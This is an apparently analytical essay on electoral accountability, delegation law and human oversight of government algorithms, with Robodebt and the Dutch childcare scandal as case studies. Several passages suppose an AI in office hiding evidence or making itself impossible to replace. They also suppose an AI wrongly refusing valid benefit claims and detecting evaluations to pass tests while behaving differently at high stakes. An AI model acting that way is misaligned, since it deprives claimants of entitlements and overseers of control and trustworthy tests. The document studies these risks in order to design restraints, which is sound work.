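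Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, used governors' approval ratings to estimate that 52% of governors would work hard in any case, and that the chance of a second term led 27% of the others to work hard in their first. Compared with a one-term limit, a two-term limit improved voters' welfare by 4.2%. About two-thirds of that gain came from discipline, as governors worked harder to win re-election. The rest came from selection, as voters kept better governors, but bad governors who imitated good ones reduced this benefit by about 30%. Elections thus seem to both discipline and select officials, though imperfectly, and a good part of their effect depends on officials wanting to stay in office.

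### Whether voters judge performance

Both accounts assume that voters respond to what officials have done. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt this in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They argue that most people vote according to group and party loyalties, and that those who judge the economy look mainly at the last few months before an election. They also argue that voters punish incumbents for events that no government controls. In their best-known example, shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916 reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the beach counties by about three percentage points. They estimate that Al Gore lost 2.8 million votes in 2000 because of droughts and floods.

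Critics have disputed both the data and the conclusions drawn from them. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall collected every fatal shark attack in American history and county results from 1872 to 2012, and reported in 2018 that they found little systematic evidence that the attacks affected presidential elections. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argued in the same year that a sensible voter might well react to a disaster, because it gives new information about how well the government had prepared. For example, a flood that no one could have prevented may still show that officials neglected a flood wall. These replies weaken the most striking examples but leave the evidence about party loyalty and short memories largely unchallenged.

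The Brazilian audits offer a more direct test, because some voters learned the auditors' findings before an election and others did not. Slough's *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations* summarises a study by Ferraz and Finan of 373 mayors who could run again in October 2004. Auditors visited 205 of their municipalities before the vote and 168 after it. Mayors audited before the vote were 3.6 percentage points less likely to be re-elected, a difference that was not statistically significant. But among them, those with more reported violations did worse, especially where there was a local radio station. Where the audit came after the vote, corrupt mayors did about as well as honest ones.

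Voters can evidently punish abuse when given specific evidence of it, but *Linkages of Electoral Accountability*, a review of the wider research, warns against generalising. It finds that results on economic voting, corruption and agreement between voters and politicians have become less favourable over the past two decades.

AI could help here without holding office. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes Rosie, a Brazilian program that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them. If such tools raised q from 0.5 to 0.9 in the worked example, the largest temptation voters could deter would rise from 1.29 to 2.31. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI models improved political knowledge, but only about as much as an ordinary internet search did.

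### The same model with an AI in office

Suppose an AI system decides benefit policy for a fixed term, after which voters choose whether to keep it. Applying the model requires a value for w, what the system gains from another term. If the system does not value office, w is zero and so is the limit on R. In every term, the system is then in the same position as a president serving a final term.

An AI system that wants nothing from office may have no temptation to abuse it, but it can still do harm. If its training rewarded keeping spending low more than deciding claims correctly, it might refuse valid claims, and the threat of replacement would give it no reason to stop.

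A system with lasting aims of its own would be different, because office is useful for almost any aim. For such a system, w could be large even if it placed no value on office itself. It might also be very patient. With d = 0.99 and p = 0.95, the limit on R rises to about 15.8, six times the figure for the human official. This higher limit means stronger deterrence only if, as Barro explicitly assumed, the incumbent cannot influence how the election is run. The more a system would lose by being removed, the more it gains by hiding evidence or making itself impossible to replace.

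Such a system might lose little by being replaced. Ferejohn distinguished officials who lose office for good from those who return when the next incumbent fails, because the two behave differently. An AI system whose successor came from the same developer and had the same aims would lose even less than a politician who expected to return.

The penalty could fall on the vendor instead. In that case, w is the company's profit from the contract and R is what it saves by cutting corners, for example by skipping expensive tests. The penalty deters the company only if it believes the government would switch to another supplier. Suppose that a well-behaved vendor has an 80% chance of renewal, and that one caught cutting corners still has a 60% chance because few rivals could do the work. If cutting corners is always detected, the limit on R falls from 2.57 to 0.64. Even a strong penalty mainly deters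 carelessness in building and supervising the system, because the vendor does not make each decision and cannot be deterred from an error it did not foresee.

Ministers can also lose office over a machine's decisions, but voters judge them on many things at once, so one faulty system may lose them few votes. Voters also judge politicians by the services that officials provide, and Slough's *Bureaucratic Quality and Electoral Accountability* shows that what voters can learn about a politician from those services depends on the quality of the officials. An AI system that ran a department very well could therefore make a poor minister look competent. Penalties for ministers and vendors are still useful because they give someone a reason to test and monitor the system.

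Testing might also replace deterrence, by selecting AI systems that would behave well without a threat. Officials can test one system on a million invented benefit claims, including some that offer an easy chance to cheat. Nobody can test a candidate for governor this way. If the system passes, officials can keep using the same version. For work whose answers people can check, such as applying a published rate, this could work better than any election.

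Bad AI systems can pass a test by imitating good ones, just as bad politicians can imitate good ones to win office. Suppose that half of the candidate systems are good and that every good one passes the test. If bad systems pass one time in ten, a system that has passed is good with probability 0.91. If bad systems recognise the test and pass nine times in ten, that probability falls to 0.53, barely above the 0.5 from choosing at random. This is a practical concern because, as Rost points out, recent models detect evaluations.

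The long-run result of Kartik and colleagues is less reassuring for AI systems than for politicians. The opportunists in their model dislike effort and reveal themselves through poor results, whereas a capable AI system might perform well for years and act differently only when the stakes were high. Politicians in the model also have fixed characters that are independent of one another, but an update can change an AI system, and candidates from one developer may share a fault that the same test misses in all of them. Most importantly, the result depends on voters always being able to replace a bad incumbent, however many replacements it takes to find a good one. Selection by testing therefore needs to be combined with some other restraint, at least for decisions that people cannot easily check or reverse.

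### Ambition against ambition

James Madison thought government needed other restraints besides elections. In the *Federalist*, a series of essays defending the proposed American constitution, he called dependence on the people the "primary control" on government but added that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions" (No. 51, 1788). In No. 48 he argued that written limits on power, which he called "parchment barriers", were not enough. He gave the examples of Virginia and Pennsylvania, whose constitutions had declared the branches of government separate but whose legislatures had taken over the other branches' powers anyway.

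Madison's solution was to give those who ran each branch the means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The president can veto laws, and each chamber of Congress can block the other. Judges hold office for life, so they need no favours from the people who appointed them. State governments and the federal government watch one another. Madison later drafted the constitutional amendment that protects a free press, which can tell voters what officials are doing.

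People can restrain a president without being especially public-spirited. Suppose a president refuses to spend money Congress has voted for housing. Members of Congress lose some of their own power, so they hold hearings. An unpaid builder sues, and a judge whom the president cannot dismiss orders the government to pay. A governor whose state expected the money joins the case, and reporters cover it because people will read about it.

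Divided powers also restrain officials in their last term, when elections no longer can. Suppose a court or legislature punishes an abuse with probability s and imposes a loss F, such as prison or disgrace. A last-term official will then resist any temptation worth up to s·F, whereas the limit was zero without this threat. With s = 0.3 and F = 5, the limit is 1.5, more than elections could deter in the worked example with even odds of detection. Avis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Brazil, estimating that a 5% increase in the non-electoral costs of corruption would reduce it by about 20%.

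Party loyalty is a well-known weakness of this arrangement. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American politicians are more loyal to their party than to their branch. Members of Congress often have little desire to restrain a president of their own party, because the president's success helps them keep their seats. The checks work much better when rival parties control different branches, or when judges and officials value their professional reputation more than their party.

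Madison's system relies on particular human motives. Politicians want power and resent losing it to rivals. Officials fear prison and disgrace, governors want to please their own states, and newspaper publishers want readers. In Federalist No. 55, Madison also wrote that he thought people needed some virtue for self-government to work. More fundamentally, rulers have needed taxpayers and soldiers, who could refuse to cooperate.

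An AI system does not automatically have any of these motives, and if several branches used the same system, it would have no rival. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on a blog run by the AI company OpenAI, Ball (2026) uses Madison's phrase about parchment barriers and argues that no single actor or small group should be able to dominate the rest. Ball proposes that people should be able to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or an organisation under human control. That would keep someone in the system who has something to lose, although Ball does not explain in the post how the tracing would work.

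Governments could also train AI systems to check one another. An AI auditor would not need ambition to examine every payment, and it might find far more abuses than a Senate committee. But Madison relied on motives that politicians already had and that no president could remove. An AI auditor would keep looking for abuses only as long as the people who controlled its training wanted it to, so it would be closer to a written limit on power than to an ambitious rival. A legislature could reduce this problem by giving control of the auditor to the opposition, which has its own reasons to expose the government's abuses.

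## Which decisions the law allows a government to delegate

Elections and rival institutions restrain people in power, and the law limits how much of that power they may delegate. Courts developed most of these limits in cases about ministers, agencies and private companies. The limits restrict the use of machines less than one might expect, because they mainly concern who had the formal authority to decide. Newer rules for automated decisions are stricter, but nearly all of them protect people whose cases a machine has decided, and they have little to do with general policy.

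### Limits on delegation between people

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give that power away, but it may let an agency fill in the details of a law that contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court set this test in *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), a case about a law that let the president adjust tariffs.

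The nondelegation test is easy to pass. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) recount in *Regulating by Robot* that courts have accepted an instruction to act in the "public interest", and that the Supreme Court has struck down legislation under the doctrine only a couple of times, all during the New Deal. In *The Myth of the Nondelegation Doctrine*, Whittington and Iuliano use more than 2,000 challenges from before 1940 to dispute the common view that the doctrine was once a strong check. Many lawyers expect the Court to tighten the test, according to Bull (2025) in *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions*, but in June 2025 the Court kept it by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

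Two other limits matter more in practice. An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, and since 2024 American courts have interpreted those statutes without deferring to the agency's reading. When an agency uses its powers, courts also check whether it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, though they rarely judge whether a rule is wise.

### Can a machine receive delegated power?

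Coglianese and Lehr argue that existing legal doctrine can accommodate machines, even those that choose regulations. In their hypothetical example, the American workplace safety agency writes several possible regulations and builds a simulation in which simulated employers learn the most profitable response to each. Officials decide in advance what counts as a good outcome, and the system selects the regulation that scores best by that standard.

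Such a system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise. Coglianese and Lehr reason that if "the public interest" is an intelligible principle, a goal precise enough to compute must be one too. Courts are hostile to giving lawmaking power to private companies, but mainly because companies have interests of their own, and Coglianese and Lehr argue that software maximises only what officials specify. Officials can also reject the system's choice or switch it off. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that the system is legally a measuring instrument, like a thermometer that food inspectors use. They cite a case in which a court let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rely on a private firm's measurements of radio audiences, because the FCC still decided which station mergers served the public.

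In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company calculates the figures behind a charge that telecoms firms pay into a federal fund. Under the FCC's rules, the charge counts as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Court accepted this because the company is subordinate to the FCC. An AI system whose decision stands unless an official stops it in time could be in much the same legal position.

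The comparison with a thermometer is the weakest part of the argument. A thermometer measures how warm the fish is, but somebody still has to decide how much food poisoning is acceptable. In the workplace example, the objective function sets the acceptable level of risk. If Congress asks only for "safe" workplaces and an engineer decides how many prevented injuries justify a million dollars in costs, the engineer has made the policy. The nondelegation doctrine would probably allow this, but more because the doctrine demands so little than because the machine resembles a thermometer.

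One of the paper's premises is also out of date. Coglianese and Lehr thought that algorithms could not write regulations from scratch, so people would always supply the options, but language models now write options too. Officials also don't set all of a language model's objectives, because a company trains it before any agency gives it instructions. That brings back the worry about private interests. The remaining argument is that a person must still sign the rule. This may well satisfy a court, but whether the signature is a meaningful safeguard depends on how well human oversight works.

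Statutes can be a bigger obstacle than the constitution. Coglianese and Lehr think a law that empowers "the Secretary" lets the Secretary use software, just as it allows the use of aides. In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), however, a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel interest on his debt. The majority held that there was no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. On that reasoning, a legislature must expressly authorise machine decisions, as Parliament did for the Secretary of State's benefit decisions in Britain.

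Judicial review may be even harder for AI decisions to pass. Bell (2021) argues that AI's opacity and its reliance on unintuitive correlations threaten three norms of administrative law: that officials judge people individually by announced criteria, that regulations are a rational means to an end, and that outsiders can review decisions. An agency that is legally allowed to use an AI system might therefore still lose in court because it cannot explain why the resulting rule makes sense.

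### Rules for automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the last exception, a government can fully automate such decisions if it first legislates to allow this.

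The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score that led a lender to refuse her a loan, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore cover a system that formally only makes recommendations. Britain inherited the rule but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most solely automated decisions with safeguards and keeps the tighter restrictions for those that use sensitive data.

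France used the GDPR's exception to permit fully automated administrative decisions, which it had previously forbidden, according to Lanna (2026), in *France*. Senators challenged the law. They argued that officials would give up their judgment of individual cases, and that self-learning algorithms would end up writing the rules. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), upheld the law on three conditions:

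- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features to the person on request. If secrecy prevents this, the algorithm cannot be the sole basis for the decision.
- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not rely on the algorithm alone in its answer.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or political opinions.

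The condition about health alone would rule out fully automated decisions on disability benefits. The court also required the authority to understand and control the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it treated each person. An algorithm that can revise its own rules therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision unless the authority controls and validates the changes.

A system that adjusted its criteria after each month's claims would fail this test if nobody checked the changes. The ban does not clearly apply to a language model, which may not revise anything once its developer has finished training it. But the court found no surrender of rule-making power because the algorithm would apply "rules and criteria defined in advance" by the authority. Nobody in a benefits office defined the criteria inside a language model. The court's reasoning suggests that a machine that made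 the rules would need a different justification.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, these include systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits, but not software that only sends an application to the right caseworker. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust the machine too much, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

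These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay came partly because the standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards, and by October 2026 they had published only one. For high-risk systems already in use when the rules start, public authorities have until August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

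American federal agencies follow guidance from the White House budget office. Its memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, train the people who operate them and, where appropriate, offer human review. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. "Principal basis" is broader than the "solely" in Article 22, so the American definition is closer to the SCHUFA ruling than to the article's wording. But a president can replace a memorandum without Congress's approval, and this one replaced guidance that was about a year old.

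All these European rules, and most of the American guidance, are about decisions that affect identifiable people. Article 22 would be difficult to apply to an AI system that set next year's housing allowance for the whole country, because the system would not be assessing any tenant's eligibility. The law on automated decisions would therefore protect people less from this choice than from a decision on a single award, even though the choice would affect far more of them.

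### Two proposals for where to draw the line

Two recent papers try to say more generally what governments should keep for people. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* is about decisions on governing AI itself, such as how dangerous a system may be before its developer must run extra tests. It draws five lessons from American administrative law:

- A legislature can balance an agent's competence against the risk that the agent pursues the wrong goals.
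- Delegation should have a specific, limited purpose, and some matters may be unsuitable for it altogether. On "major questions", Congress must be explicit about what it is giving away.
- Procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A judge who cannot assess a chemical standard can still check that the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not ones it invented later.
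- Public participation improves decisions and makes them more legitimate. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it, and AI systems would have to do something similar.
- Relying on someone more expert is not always a mistake. Congress would have to rebuild itself to do all the work of its agencies.

In a preliminary analysis, the paper applies these lessons to three decisions. An AI system could research and propose a risk threshold under clear guidance, though an accountable person might still decide whether to accept it. An AI system could also allocate the staff who look for flaws in AI models, if it explained its choices and people approved large changes. And if access to computing power became essential to daily life, people might need enforceable rights against whoever rationed it.

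Its third lesson is the most useful but the least secure. Procedure works on human agencies partly because a convincing record takes many people months to produce, and some of them would object to a false one. An AI system could produce a thousand pages of orderly reasons for almost any conclusion in an afternoon, so for now a good record is weaker evidence when an AI has written it. The paper expresses hope that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings will reveal more about its motives than anyone can learn about an agency's. If they do, courts could demand more of AI systems than of officials.

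Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, propose a firmer limit, a "non-delegable core" of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a person must take part in making these decisions, not just review the results afterwards. The limit is part of what they call "digital statecraft", the practice of governing digital systems, and governing with them, effectively and legitimately.

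They argue that legitimate authority needs someone who bears responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule, and that this authority must be traceable through an unbroken chain to the public. An AI system cannot bear responsibility, so a chain that ends in one has nobody responsible at that end. This argument does not depend on machines making worse decisions than people. Better technology makes the problem worse, because people feel less able to overrule a system as its performance improves.

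Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people still decide because they wrote the system's rules. They reply that core decisions are precisely those that rules don't settle. The second is that a second AI system could check the original one, but they argue that this only makes the chain longer. The third, which they take most seriously, is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept that these gains are real, but reply that they improve the decisions without making anyone answerable for them.

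This argument's conclusion is broader than its reasoning supports. Ministers answer for thousands of payments they never saw, so accountability does not generally require a person to be present at the decision. Presence matters most when a mistake is irreversible, because holding someone to account afterwards will not undo it. The reply about rules is also in tension with the definition. The four criteria are alternatives, so coercion alone should be enough to make a decision core, but the reply depends on every core decision requiring judgment beyond the rules.

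Engin and colleagues argue that many small decisions can add up to one that belongs in the core. Removing one post from a platform matters little, but millions of such choices can narrow what a whole society reads and discusses. Involving a person in every decision would not help, because no single decision reveals the pattern. They instead call for an institution that monitors the total effect and has the power to correct it.

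### A parking fine, a benefit rule and a declaration of war

A parking fine is an easy case for the administrative law approach because a council has fixed the rule and the penalty, a camera can record the evidence, and the driver can appeal to a person who will consider an excuse such as a medical emergency. Taken literally, the non-delegable core would include parking fines, because a fine is coercive, and that is an odd result. It makes more sense to follow the paper's own reply about rules and exclude from the core any decision that a published rule settles completely and a refund can reverse.

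Small decisions can still add up to a larger problem. If the system sends wardens wherever they issued the most fines last month, it may soon concentrate them on streets where people have no driveways and tend to be poorer. Every appeal would fail because each fine would be correct, and only someone who compared fines with incomes across the whole city would notice the problem.

For a benefit rule, much depends on how the legislature words the delegation. If Parliament told an AI system to set the housing allowance so that it covered three in ten local rents, the system would mostly be calculating. An instruction to set a "fair" rate might count as an intelligible principle, but it would leave the system to make a policy choice. The other lessons from administrative law then become important: explicit authority for a choice worth billions of pounds, published reasons, public comment and a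 minister who can refuse. Engin and colleagues would go further and have the minister make the choice, because it requires moral judgment. That seems right for the rate itself, though a machine could still calculate the options.

The effects of decisions made by people can accumulate too. Freezing the allowance for one year saves a modest amount, but if rents keep rising, several freezes in a row can change the benefit's purpose without any minister deciding to change it.

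A declaration of war meets all four criteria for the non-delegable core, and the case for a person's presence is strongest here because no later inquiry can reverse the deaths. Administrative law offers less help. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but in 2001 Congress authorised the president to use force against those he "determines" were behind the September 11 attacks, and later presidents relied on that law for two decades. American courts have usually declined to rule on such decisions, and no government invites public comment before an attack, so the procedures that compensate for ignorance elsewhere are mostly missing. This is a good reason to put war among the matters that nobody may delegate to a machine.

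Existing law on AI barely addresses which military decisions a government may delegate. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement, not a treaty. A country can drift into war through smaller decisions, such as which ships to stop and which aircraft to turn back. A rule that reserved only the formal declaration of war for Congress would not cover most of these decisions.

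### AI that drafts laws and regulations

Drafting is harder to classify. It looks like a task, because a legislature or minister still has to approve the text, but a draft contains many policy choices that perhaps nobody asked for. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. No rule against delegation would have stopped the ordinance, because elected councillors had approved the full text.

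The United Arab Emirates has made drafting laws with AI a national project. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, so that AI can track the effects of laws and suggest changes. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Legal authority remains with the country's rulers, who still issue the laws. The Federal National Council, which is only partly elected, has an advisory role, and the public has few ways to challenge a poor draft.

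*The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the US Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, had built an AI tool to identify federal regulations for repeal. The housing department had reportedly used it to help decide on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. According to meeting notes, its general counsel told staff that the department did not need perfect rules, only "good enough" ones.

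American law probably allows an agency to use AI to write a rule, provided that an authorised official adopts the rule and the agency follows the usual procedure. But that procedure could become a formality. Coglianese and Lehr foresaw software that would summarise public comments and draft regulatory text. If one system writes the rule, summarises the objections and drafts the replies, the official who signs the rule may never see the best argument against it. Courts could respond by requiring agencies to keep the instructions they gave the system and the drafts they rejected, to help judges check whether the published reasons were the real ones.

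The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists systems that draft court judgments as high-risk, but the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention systems that draft legislation. This is a gap because a statute binds everyone, whereas a judgment mainly binds the parties. Defenders of the omission usually point out that legislators debate a bill before they pass it, which is a fair reason to worry less about a short, controversial bill than about a long technical regulation that few people read.

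The greater risk with those technical regulations is that small choices accumulate. Suppose a model tends to draft appeal deadlines of 14 days where a human drafter would have allowed 30. An official might reasonably accept that in one regulation. But if agencies used the same model for hundreds of regulations, they would shorten the time for appeals across the whole government without any minister or legislator having considered whether to do so.

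## What human oversight achieves in practice

Human oversight is a person's power to understand, question, correct or stop a machine's decision. An official exercises it when signing a regulation written by a machine. Many laws on automated decisions rely on this power, but an official may hold it only formally. Oversight is nominal when someone has the formal right to change the outcome, and effective when that person would in practice notice most serious mistakes and correct them in time.

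Effective oversight has five requirements. A caseworker who reviews a machine's recommendation on a housing claim needs time to read the file and enough information to judge the recommendation, including the tenant's documents and the machine's grounds. The caseworker must also be able to spot mistakes, have the authority to reverse them, and be willing to do so even if it annoys a manager. If any of these is missing, the oversight may be only nominal.

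*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents. Twenty restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the term.

### An official with 400 recommendations a day

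Suppose a council's AI system makes recommendations on 400 housing claims a day, and one official must approve or reject each one. If the official works just under eight hours without breaks, they have about 70 seconds per claim. Most adults could read about 280 words in that time, which is less than a typical tenancy agreement.

Suppose also that 2% of the recommendations are wrong, or eight a day, and that a proper check takes ten minutes. The official has time for 46 checks a day. If the official picks 46 claims at random to check and approves the rest unchecked, the official will catch about one of the eight errors and approve the other seven.

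A manager or a tribunal can fairly ask this official how they chose which claims to check, whether they missed anything obvious, and whether they warned anyone that they could not check the rest. Whoever set the workload, not the official, should answer for errors that nobody could have found in 70 seconds. Checking every claim properly would take nine officials, so a council that employs one has decided to leave most claims unchecked, whatever its policy on human review.

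The approval rate doesn't measure whether oversight is effective. An official who accepts 99% of an AI system's recommendations could be checking them carefully and finding few errors, or could be missing many. Airports test their security staff by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens and counting how many the staff notice. A council could likewise add some invented claims with known errors to the cases its officials review and count how many they catch.

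### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the human reviewers. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated system to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Claimants had reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had figures from employers that covered much longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported.

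Averaging income over the year works only for people with a steady income. Suppose someone earned A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives an income of A$650 in every fortnight, so the person would seem to have hidden A$650 a fortnight while unemployed, even though they had reported their income correctly.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file, spoke to the claimant and could demand information from employers before deciding that a debt existed. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes for periods five years earlier, according to the royal commission report quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files for each year of tax data. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000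 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) quote the commission's finding that one phase of the scheme involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them.

Several people had the chance to stop the scheme. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The proposal sent to a cabinet committee the following March did not mention averaging and said that the way officials assessed income would not change. A pilot then suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, but managers went ahead.

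In January 2017 a long-serving employee told a journalist that the system was producing false debts and that staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence they already had. The department dismissed the claims as incorrect. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began an inquiry, but officials in both departments misled the Ombudsman's office, and Social Services concealed the 2014 advice. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the department neither appealed them nor changed the scheme.

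A Federal Court case finally forced the government to act. In November 2019, shortly before the court declared a debt based on averaging invalid, the government said it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, more than four years after the scheme began and five years after the legal advice. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that the scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion, but saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. A second class action settlement has taken the total cost to the government past A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that claimants who chose an individual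 assessment under that settlement will start to receive payments in mid-2028, which is 13 years after the scheme began.

Officials faced mild consequences. A government taskforce found that two former heads of the Department of Human Services and ten other public servants had breached the code of conduct, SBS reported. The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them. It did so only after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues about the original proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Voters had re-elected the government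 in May 2019, while the scheme was still running.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority kept human reviewers but gave them too little information. The authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications by their risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials did not learn why an application had scored high.

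The model caused only part of the harm. Human investigators also treated all the parents who used a particular childcare agency as suspects, and in one such case in 2014 the authority stopped payments to about 300 families. When parents made a small mistake, such as failing to pay a minor part of the childcare costs, officials often demanded back the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this harsh reading of the law until October 2019.

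In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly in the 2014 case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation that August, but the authority still did not pay. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists uncovered more of what had happened. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament and the courts.

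Prime minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, nearly eight years after the model came into use and more than six years after the 2014 case. A junior finance minister had already resigned over the scandal. But Rutte's party came first in the election two months later, and he remained prime minister until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but this only moved money within the state. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised them at least €30,000 each, or more than €1.2 billion in total.

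### Experiments on deference to automated advice

Experiments suggest that employing more reviewers would have helped either government less than one might hope. "Automation bias" is the tendency to trust automated advice too readily, for example by following it when other evidence contradicts it. In the studies Green reviewed, people were generally poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. Police officers in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overruled risk assessment tools, but often to detain people the tools had recommended releasing. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

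In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no evidence that people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants (605, 904 and 1,345 in the three experiments) judged teachers after seeing a prediction of performance that other evidence contradicted. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The third experiment, which tested civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find this effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

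These results are evidence against the idea that officials defer more to machines than to human experts. They are less reassuring about oversight, because a reviewer who trusts an algorithm only as much as a human expert may still approve a bad recommendation from either. The second experiment also suggests that prejudice can influence which recommendations people question, so a reviewer may fail to correct a system's biased recommendations.

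Oversight can work under better conditions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault produced some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. The staff had other information about the family and the authority to depart from the score. The paper also cites evidence that people rely less on automated advice when they expect to answer for their decisions, and that time pressure may make them rely on it more. The official with 70 seconds per claim is therefore especially poorly placed to catch errors.

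Language models can also make review harder, because they can support a wrong answer with a fluent argument. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six medical cases, along with suggestions from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of the doctors saw suggestions that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

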